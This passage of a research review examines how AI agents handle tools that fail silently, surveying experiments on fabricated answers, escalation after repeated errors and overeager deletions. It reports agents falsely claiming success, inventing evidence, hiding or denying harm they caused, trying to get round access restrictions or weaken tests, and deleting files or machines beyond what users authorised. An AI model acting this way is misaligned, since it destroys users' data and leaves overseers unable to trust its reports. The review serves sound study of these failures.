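False tool reports mislead the agent, but an agent can also mislead the user by falsely claiming to have finished a task, even if every tool was accurate. On AppWorld, the best predictors of a false claim were long series of requests that only read data, with no request to change anything before the agent declared the task finished. In such runs, the agent can't have been misled by the reply to a change request, because it never made one.

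The 75.8% therefore can't be used to estimate *s*, the share of failed commands that look successful, in the earlier rule for when to check. It measures what agents report after failing, not what their tools report to them. Some of the claims may still have started with a misleading tool result, because an agent that believes a false result will repeat it, but Advani's AppWorld labels don't separate those runs from the rest.

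Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with invented evidence in 26% of failed runs. 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, too late to have caused the failure. In the ROGUE-AI replays, where some of the failures did destroy data, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. These omissions and denials are another reason to distrust incident reports that rely on the agent's own account.

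A false claim can still lead to damage if someone acts on it. A user who reads that a backup is complete may delete the originals. An agent can make the same mistake when it hands part of its work to another agent and receives the answer as a tool result. If the second agent falsely claims to have finished, the first agent is dealing with a silent failure like any other.

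## Experiments in which tools fail without saying so

Fault-injection experiments can show what an agent would have done if a failed tool had returned a clear error, which incident reports and recorded runs rarely reveal. In most of these experiments, agents handle explicit errors much better than plausible wrong results, which they often accept. Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers from agents rather than lost data.

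### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output. In the broken condition, they replaced a digit in the calculator's answer, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, and gave no error message. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25.

With the broken calculator, the models did up to 47% worse than they had with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent reasoning to support it. They did much better when they had a reason to doubt the tool. For example, when GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning that the calculator could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

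The models were also better at spotting errors when that was their only job. In a test where half the outputs were right, so guessing would score 50%, GPT-4 correctly accepted or rejected 92% of all outputs and the weaker Command-R 62%. Errors that changed more characters were easier to spot, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less, so models are more likely to miss a wrong number that looks like the right one.

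These models are now old, and they couldn't call the calculator again because its output was part of the prompt. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 newer models working tools and altered what the tools returned. The table gives the average share of runs in which an agent used the altered content in its final answer.

| Tool | What the researchers altered | All questions | Questions the model answers correctly without the tool |
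|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer, replaced by a plausible alternative | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | One main claim in the summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | Every number the program printed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better measure of misplaced trust, since an agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to believe its tool. Even in that column, believing a web search can be sensible, because a fact may have changed since the model's training. The code results are harder to excuse, because arithmetic doesn't change. They range from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano.

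Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on a subset of the questions with four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time. On questions they could answer unaided, they adopted it 33% to 40% of the time.

Some agents noticed that something was wrong. They often made extra tool calls after an altered result, and in some runs their reasoning questioned the result or even stated the right answer. They still gave the user the wrong answer, usually without a warning.

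### Nine faults on a real file system

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed, RetryRealistic, that is closer to the work in which agents lose data. It gives the agent a fresh folder of real files for each run, along with small databases and a local web server. The agent has eight tools, which let it read files, write files, list a folder, check whether a file exists, run shell commands, query a database, send web requests and do arithmetic. Each of the 30 tasks needs between two and seven tool calls, has a known right answer, and can be completed another way if the first approach fails.

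The researchers used nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, with a 50% chance that each retry would work, while the other six persisted. Some errors were real. For a permission error, the researchers removed access to the file so that the operating system refused the request. Each task specified which tool call would fail, so every model that made that call met the fault at the same point.

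Four models attempted each task three times under each type of fault that applied to it, making 525 runs with a fault per model and 2,100 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known answer and graded it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. As a check, two other models graded a sample of the runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them.

| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
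|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered and found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated more than three times as often.

The type of fault mattered more. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows fabrications as a share of all runs in which the agent did not get the right answer.

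| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications among failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Command failed with a non-zero exit code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
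| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Kaynar and colleagues emphasise that agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs after partial results but failed honestly in 78.1% after permission errors, which compares rates of two different outcomes. Fabrication was about as common after a permission error (15.3%) as after a timeout (14.7%). Honest failure was common after permission errors largely because agents almost never found the right answer. In the main runs, the testbed stopped them from changing a file's permissions, though a separate trial allowed it. The last column gives a fairer comparison. When agents missed the right answer, they fabricated one 63% of the time after a partial result and 16% of the time after a permission error.

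The fabrication rate for partial results is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the query returned only one row. If there were 324 partial-result runs in all, as in a later trial on the same tasks, about 223 contained incomplete or altered data. Agents fabricated in about 124 of the 324. If they did so in a tenth of the unaffected runs, they fabricated in about half of the affected ones.

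The type of fault explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication between runs, and the model explains 3.8%. The rest must come from other sources, such as the task and chance. Knowing which fault an agent encountered therefore helps predict fabrication on average, but is little help in predicting it in a single run.

### Changing only the content of the result

The nine faults differ in several ways at once, including which tool fails and whether retrying helps. To isolate the effect of the tool's output, Kaynar and colleagues took 27 of the tasks, made the same tool fail at the same point in each, and varied only what it returned.

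| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that misleading content causes fabrication. With a clear refusal, correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%, while honest failures hardly changed. An agent seems to look elsewhere for the data when one source refuses to provide them, but it has no reason to do so when it receives half of them.

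Empty results turned out to be closer to refusals than to partial results. They are ambiguous, but at least they give an agent nothing to build a wrong total from. (The test doesn't reveal whether an empty result might provoke a destructive command, as the Replit agent claimed.)

The effect differed greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it returned a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, fabricated in 37% and 33% of runs respectively, so a clear error helped it little.

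### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on them.

In one example, the revenue in a table totaled $48,750. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added up the rows it had and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The sum was right for those rows, but the missing ones contained another $16,750, about a third of the total. Adding the numbers again would have given the same result, so the agent needed a separate count of the rows in the table to find the mistake.

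The same mistake could destroy data if the agent had to move the rows to a new table and delete the old one. It would copy the half it had received, see no error, and delete the old table, losing the other half of the rows.

In runs with persistent faults, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed. The counts don't fit the idea that agents fabricate under pressure, after retrying a broken tool until they run out of options.

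| Retries of the same failed call | Runs | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The table mostly reflects which fault the agent met, so it doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. A partial result doesn't look like a failure, so runs with that fault are mostly in the first row and raise its fabrication rate. Among runs with a permission or login error, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

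The two faults that returned damaged data, the partial result and the malformed output, provide more direct evidence. They occurred in 609 runs. In 554 of these, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeating it probably wouldn't have helped much here, because a repeated call returned damaged data again. The agent would have had to suspect the result and look somewhere else.

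#### The effect of written reasoning

In the main runs, the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every type of fault, and after partial results it went from 38% to 52%.

The share of correct answers barely changed, at 45.5% instead of 45.6%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out the reasoning seems to let an agent notice that a result looks incomplete and admit it.

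Other results on reasoning are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false results with each of the three tools, but Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length noticed faults less often than their sibling models. Separately trained models can differ in many ways besides reasoning, so removing the reasoning from the same model is a cleaner test. However, that test doesn't show whether more reasoning than usual would help.

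### Explicit and implicit failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared visible and hidden failures on a larger set of tasks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking the weather, booking flights and sending email. Nine models attempted each of the benchmark's 400 tasks without a fault and with four kinds of fault.

An explicit fault returns an error, such as a 404 code, while an implicit fault returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can be temporary, so that a retry fixes it, or permanent. An agent counts as recovered if it successfully retries the call after a temporary fault, finds another valid route around a permanent one, or stops when no other route exists.

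| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

These are average recovery rates. The bottom row follows from the gaps of 53.75 and 20.54 percentage points that Zhu and colleagues report. On average, the recovery rate was about 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because agents handled even the explicit ones badly, so their recovery rate had less far to drop.

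The temporary faults make the clearest comparison, because a retry fixes them whether the tool returns an error or a wrong result. Agents nearly always retried after an error but mostly did not after a wrong result, which suggests that they failed to notice the fault rather than lacked a way to fix it.

The rates in the table also come from a favourable setting, in which the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail and explained how to recover. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without faults, 49% with temporary explicit (visible) faults and just under 6% with temporary implicit (hidden) ones. The warning raised the rate with explicit faults to 75.5%, close to the fault-free rate, but the rate with implicit faults to only 27.75%.

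Among the six open-weight models (those published for anyone to run), a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery from faults. Six models are a small sample, and these come from several developers and differ in more than size.

### Some silent failures are easier to notice

Sethi and colleagues compared eight kinds of failed result. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented a value as fact or gave a false excuse, such as a policy that did not exist. The main analysis covers 688 questions, 86 for each kind of failure.

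| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the required field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The zero for explicit errors fits the general pattern, but the highest figure needs careful reading because Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as a fabrication if it only repeats the unusable text. A reply that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is a poor answer, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone and is less serious than an invented sum of money.

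Cut-off responses did the least harm among the silent failures here, while partial results did the most in RetryRealistic. These findings are compatible. In the account-balance test, the cut removed the value the model needed, so the gap was obvious. In the revenue example, half the rows were enough to calculate a total. Truncated results seem most dangerous when they leave enough data to continue the task. For example, an agent can still act on the names it received from a folder listing that stopped early.

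Some wrong results can't be detected from the response alone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a benchmark in which agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The server applied the conditions wrongly, for example by ignoring one, and returned only a number. An agent could discover the fault only by sending further queries, such as repeating the count without one of the conditions.

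Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs on average. Three newer models averaged 70.2%, with GPT-5.6 Luna wrong in 59.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 89.4%. Sol could do the task, since it had answered 98.6% of the same kind of question correctly when the server worked, but in these runs it had no sign that the number was false.

### How common silent faults are in real tools

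Three surveys indicate that many real tools fail silently, as the tools in these experiments did, at least when the request contains a mistake or asks for something the tool only partly supports.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports a test in which researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Ten services ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested, with no error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

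The size of the error varied widely. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too large and might make a careful reader suspicious. On iNaturalist, where people record sightings of plants and animals, the count was 18,185 instead of 11,212, and nothing about that number looks wrong.

These probes measure how services respond to a mistake, not how often agents make one. When the documentation was right, the seven open-weight models gave the correct count in 92.1% of runs on nine of the services, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so every time. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the open-weight models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. Outdated documentation could therefore make a reliable agent unreliable without producing an error message.

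Commercial services also fail silently. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 companies. Some of the rules for valid requests were in a form that software can check, such as a list of permitted values, while others appeared only in a written description. Excluding requests that the service interpreted correctly anyway, 44 of the 61 that broke a rule given only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a checkable rule.

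In one case, a search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees should have found 28,417 people. When the researchers wrote the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884, the same number as with no range.

The perfect score for checkable rules is little evidence of how the companies themselves handle mistakes, because all the requests went through an intermediary, Monid, whose software rejected 110 of the 111 before they reached the company. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Their results do show that an intermediary can catch a mistake if it has a precise rule to check, and that it lets other mistakes through.

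They also ran agents against such services. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a different value in only 11 and never found the data. In 41% of the 94 runs it told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One agent removed the filter and received more than 42 million records. That was harmless in a search, but it would be dangerous in a task that ended with deleting the search results.

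Singh and colleagues studied the software between agents and scientific databases, using ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to research tools. A separate agent searched the tools' documentation for likely faults and wrote tests for them. Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 of these tests by hand and confirmed the 91 silent failures mentioned earlier.

Of those, 52 arose in the database's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts this interface for the agent. For example, ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, combines submissions from different laboratories into an overall classification. The wrapper drops the field that identifies which submissions contributed to the classification, so an agent can't tell from the result which ones did. Missing data or fields were the most frequent problem, with 38 cases.

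The audit also gives the experiments some support from outside the laboratory. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often did not mention silent ones.

### From wrong answers to lost data

The surveys show that many real services can return misleading results, and the experiments mainly measure how often agents accept such results. Neither measures how often an agent would then destroy data.

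That last step could be less likely than these results suggest, because an agent may check more carefully before deleting a table than before reporting a total. But an agent that has noticed nothing wrong has no particular reason to check, so the step could be just as likely. The replay of the iCloud loss is more direct evidence, because agents did delete the originals, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

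Most of the experiments also altered data that the agent was reading, so they test partial results more than silent failures in the narrow sense, such as a copy command that copies nothing. Silent failures may be easier or harder to notice than partial results. After a failed copy, an agent can list the destination and see that it is empty, whereas half a table looks complete. But a successful copy often prints nothing either, so the agent may have no reason to check.

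The exact rates may not hold for other models. Within RetryRealistic alone, fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. Two of its four models belong to the Llama 3.1 family of 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer and larger, made the same kind of mistake, but their results don't show whether they make it as often on files and databases.

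Finally, the researchers placed the faults where the task depended on the result, so the average fabrication rate of 17.3% describes runs in which something important was meant to go wrong. If one ordinary task in 50 met such a fault, the same rate would produce about one fabrication in 290 tasks. The real frequency of such faults is unknown and probably differs a great deal between a well-documented database and an assortment of shell commands.

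## Studies of what agents do after repeated errors

An agent that notices an error may respond by escalating to destructive actions. Experiments show that persistent obstacles lead some agents to take actions they otherwise avoid. It is much less certain that obstacles also lead them to destroy data, because most of these studies counted other kinds of misbehaviour.

### From a mild command to a forceful one

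Escalation could plausibly start when a mild command fails without a clear reason. The agent might guess that something is in the way and delete, reset or override it. Forceful commands often work where mild ones fail because they skip a safety check. For example, `rm -rf` deletes a folder that still contains files, which `rmdir` can't do. When the forceful command works, the agent sees no error, which seems to confirm its guess.

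A clear error message doesn't always prevent a destructive action. Git refuses an update that would overwrite local changes and reports the reason, but an agent can still clear the error by running `git reset --hard`, which discards those changes.

An unclear message is harder to handle because the right response may depend on something the agent hasn't seen. Suppose a program tidies a company's order records. It creates the file `orders.lock` when it starts and deletes it when it finishes. In between, it writes the records to `orders.new`, which then replaces `orders.db`. If the lock file already exists, the program won't start.

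| | Stale lock | Live lock |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An earlier run crashed and left the file behind | Another run is still working |
| Message | "orders.lock exists" | "orders.lock exists" |
| If the agent waits | Nothing changes | The other run finishes and deletes the lock |
| If the agent deletes the lock and starts the program | The program runs normally | Two runs write to `orders.new` at once, and a damaged file may replace `orders.db` |

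An agent that retries three times in a minute learns almost nothing about whether a lock is still in use, because active and abandoned locks produce the same error each time. If the lock file contains the number of the process that created it, the agent can check whether that process is still running. This check can mislead, because computers reuse process numbers, and on a shared disk the process may be running on another machine. The age of the file is weaker evidence, since a process that is still running after a long time also has an old lock file.

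With a message such as "locked by process 4127, which is still running", an agent would not have to guess whether the lock was in use. It could still stop the process and delete the lock, but it would then be overriding a restriction it understood.

### Carrying on after the evidence is clear

The most direct experiment on obstacles is in *Knowing When to Stop* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They took 102 tasks that require an agent to fix a bug in a Python project, and injected twelve conditions that interfere with the work.

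| Kind of condition | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent has no permission to change the source files | Report that it needs outside help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Keep the repair and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The sandbox rejects two calls and then recovers | Try again |
| Wrong task description | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report this |

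Eight models attempted the tasks with a budget of 80 steps. An agent could always end a run honestly by marking its work as unverified.

Chen and colleagues judged each agent by what it had already seen. For every lasting condition, they specified what evidence should convince an agent that it was stuck. For example, an agent that can't change the source files should recognize this after a refused edit and either a check of who owns the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. The researchers then counted the tool calls after that point.

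A lost sandbox is hard to diagnose for the same reason as the lock file, because the temporary and permanent versions return the same connection error. The temporary fault clears after two failed calls, so the researchers considered the evidence sufficient only after three failures in a row. An agent outside the experiment wouldn't know that three failures were enough.

Under the six lasting barriers, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs used up the budget.

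In 166 of the 4,344 runs with a lasting barrier (3.8%), the agent's later calls included at least one request that the researchers classed as unsafe. No agent made such a request in the 816 runs without a fault or the 1,632 runs with a temporary one. The agents had the same bugs to repair in each case, so this is good evidence that lasting barriers cause unsafe requests. The unsafe categories cover attempts to get round access restrictions and changes that undermine the existing tests, but not deletion of data. The count includes requests that the system refused.

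All of the unsafe requests came after the evidence was sufficient. This is less informative than it sounds, because most of each run took place after that point, and an agent has little reason to bypass a restriction before encountering one.

The results for individual models don't support a simple link between persistence and unsafe requests.

| Model | Average calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that the harness had to stop | Runs with an unsafe request |
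|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely stopped by itself but made unsafe requests in only 3 of its 543 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself and made them in 22 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for 98 of the 166 runs with unsafe requests, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

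When the sandbox was permanently lost, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent can therefore respond to a long series of errors by running the same harmless command dozens of times, or many small variations on it, without escalating.

The agents also attempted each task with an added tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it. Among pairs of runs in which the agent gathered sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the share with a later unsafe request fell from 3.9% without it to 0.7% with it, and the share that the harness had to stop fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Some unsafe requests therefore seem to depend on what else the agent can do when it gets stuck. But the runs with the tool were also shorter, which left less time for unsafe requests, and the experiment doesn't separate these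 two explanations.

In ten runs with a temporary sandbox fault, the tool also led the agent to hand over a task that it could have continued, and all ten repairs failed.

### Loops of failed calls in everyday use

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how often Meta's coding assistant got stuck in ordinary use, where most sessions contain no deliberately placed barrier. They used language models to classify a random sample of about 43,000 sessions from five weeks, and required at least 80% of the alarms to be correct.

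The classifiers found loops in 5.2% of sessions and repeated tool call failures in 14.0%. A loop means repetition with little or no progress, such as three or more similar calls in a row. A tool call failure means the agent keeps calling a tool incorrectly, or ignores an error and doesn't change its approach. The 14.0% figure therefore mostly measures the agent's mistakes rather than faults in the tools. Newer models don't necessarily loop less, since the loop rate was 3.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.2% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

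Nanda and colleagues have no category for destroyed data. The closest category is unrequested changes, which includes harmless edits and appeared in 6.6% of sessions. About 65% of the sessions with tool call failures showed no other kind of misbehaviour, so at most about 35% of the sessions with failures also contained unrequested changes. The published figures don't show the actual overlap or how often the failures came first.

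In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 benchmark runs and found that agents reran identical tests without changing their fix in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the harness and model. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and kept getting the same error. Rerunning the test wasted money, but it was not a more forceful response to the error.

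### Excessive actions without an obstacle

Agents also delete things they shouldn't when nothing has gone wrong. Qu and colleagues studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), using 500 ordinary requests that an agent could complete without exceeding what the user had authorised. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

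The researchers collected about 7,500 runs from four agent products and six models. They checked the recorded actions and the final state of the files against a list of forbidden actions for each scenario. The share of runs with at least one forbidden action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, which more often asks before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code.

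Qu and colleagues did not inject errors, and their results don't show whether errors preceded the forbidden actions, though their categories offer a rough clue. The table gives rates from a second round of runs.

| Type of scenario | Number of scenarios | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up that goes too far | 25 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
| Destruction of data | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
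| Removal of an obstacle | 25 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| All types | 500 | 12.4% | 2.3% | 8.5% | 12.9% |

The scenarios about removing an obstacle have below-average rates of excessive actions in all four products. This is weak evidence that obstacles are not the main cause of such actions, because each row covers only 25 scenarios and the tasks differ in other ways. An obstacle also doesn't have to produce an error message.

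The overall rates are probably somewhat too high, because people who reviewed a sample of 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 alarms. The six false alarms all came from a scenario type that the table doesn't list separately, so they don't affect the comparison between the three types shown.

In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had authorised also raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much weaker in the full set, where other features of the scenarios varied too. For GLM-4.6, it was 17.1 percentage points in the smaller set and 2.6 in the full set.

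*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found excessive actions in 19.5% of cases. Its scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents do this in everyday work.

These results make incident reports harder to interpret. If an agent deletes a folder after three errors, the errors may have led to the deletion, but the agent might also have deleted it if every command had worked. To find out, investigators would need to compare the run with error-free runs of the same task.

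### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their models for destructive actions, and one of OpenAI's findings comes close to the escalation hypothesis. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. Such edits can obstruct the agent but don't necessarily produce an error. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. OwnYourAI, a company that reposted the card, lists scores for avoiding destructive actions of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

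OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test that requires the model to complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. For preserving those changes, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna 0.81 and 0.73. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

In a second test, OpenAI took sessions in which its own staff had used coding agents and let GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same points, with another model simulating the tools. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. The published results don't compare sessions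 with and without repeated errors, so they don't confirm the link to persistence.

In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers), but GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find their names where it searched. It chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. Because the user had already asked for a deletion, the failed lookup affected which machines the model acted on more than how destructive its actions were. The account is a monitoring system's summary, and OpenAI doesn't report how often failed lookups ended harmlessly.

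In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for destructive actions with a simulated system and with recorded Claude Code sessions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the assessment, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview in a test of destructive actions on production systems.

For the other test, Anthropic cut recorded sessions off just before a model did something destructive, then let models continue from there. *Claude Code*, a page from the same set of unofficial notes, reports that Opus 4.6 acted destructively in about 40% of continuations of its own sessions, and Mythos Preview in about 15%. Opus 4.6 had done something destructive at that point in every original session, so the same model often acts differently after the same history of commands and outputs. This is another reason we can't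 tell from a single log whether the errors in it caused a deletion.

Results for later models are mostly better. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. But Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic examined that model's internal activity and concluded that it recognises such actions as transgressive while it takes them. If so, these actions don't always begin with a false belief, and clearer tool output alone may not prevent them.

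### When the stronger command is the right one

A task can also require a more forceful response to an error. In 24 tasks with a permission error, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the file permissions, which was not allowed in the main runs.

Permission to repair the environment raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers from 9.7% (7 of 72 runs) to 81.9% (59 of 72). Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model, improved only from 0% to 4.2%. A rule forbidding any stronger command after an error would have prevented most of DeepSeek-V4's correct answers.

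The same kind of command was useless against one of the barriers that Chen and colleagues created, because the system administrator owned the source files and the agent had no right to change their permissions. An agent may see "Permission denied" in both cases. It can tell them apart by checking who owns the file or by trying the change once. It can usually reverse a mistaken permission change, but if it deletes a lock to test whether it's stale and the lock is still in use, it can't undo the damage to `orders.db`.

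However, changing permissions isn't always acceptable, because someone may have blocked access to a file on purpose. In their tests, Kaynar and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer without considering whether the owner would have approved of the change.

In the same testbed, agents that kept retrying mostly failed and reported the failure honestly. This is also evidence against the idea that repeated errors usually lead to harmful behavior, but the testbed's restricted shell gave agents few ways to take more drastic action.

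### The experiment that nobody has published

No published study appears to vary the clarity of an error message and measure how much data the agent destroys. Kaynar and colleagues changed what a tool returned but graded only answers. Chen and colleagues compared obstacles but did not count deletions. The ROGUE-AI replays measured real damage but added notes to the tool output instead of changing error messages. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that the same models behave very differently in different agent frameworks and attributes this partly to the tool interface, but those frameworks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of error wording.

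The lock file would make a suitable test. Researchers could create both a stale and a live lock, show some agents only "orders.lock exists", tell others whether the process is still running, and inspect `orders.db` afterward. Destructive actions may be rare, so the test would need many runs. If the vague message led to damage in 4% of runs, close to the rate of unsafe requests under lasting barriers, and the clear message reduced this to 1%, researchers would need about 420 runs with each message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to count the runs in which an agent left a stale lock in place, because an agent that never deletes a lock would look safe but could never finish the job after a crash.

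## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried remedies that rely on the model, a second model monitoring it, or the harness to detect the problem. Instructions to the model help mainly when a tool has reported an error. When a tool returns a wrong result without an error, having the harness detect the fault and withhold the result works much better, because agents often use suspect results even after a warning.

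These trials measure wrong answers, repeated actions and hidden side effects. None covers the central case of the false-success route, in which a command fails, its output looks like success, and the agent then deletes something.

### Instructions to the model

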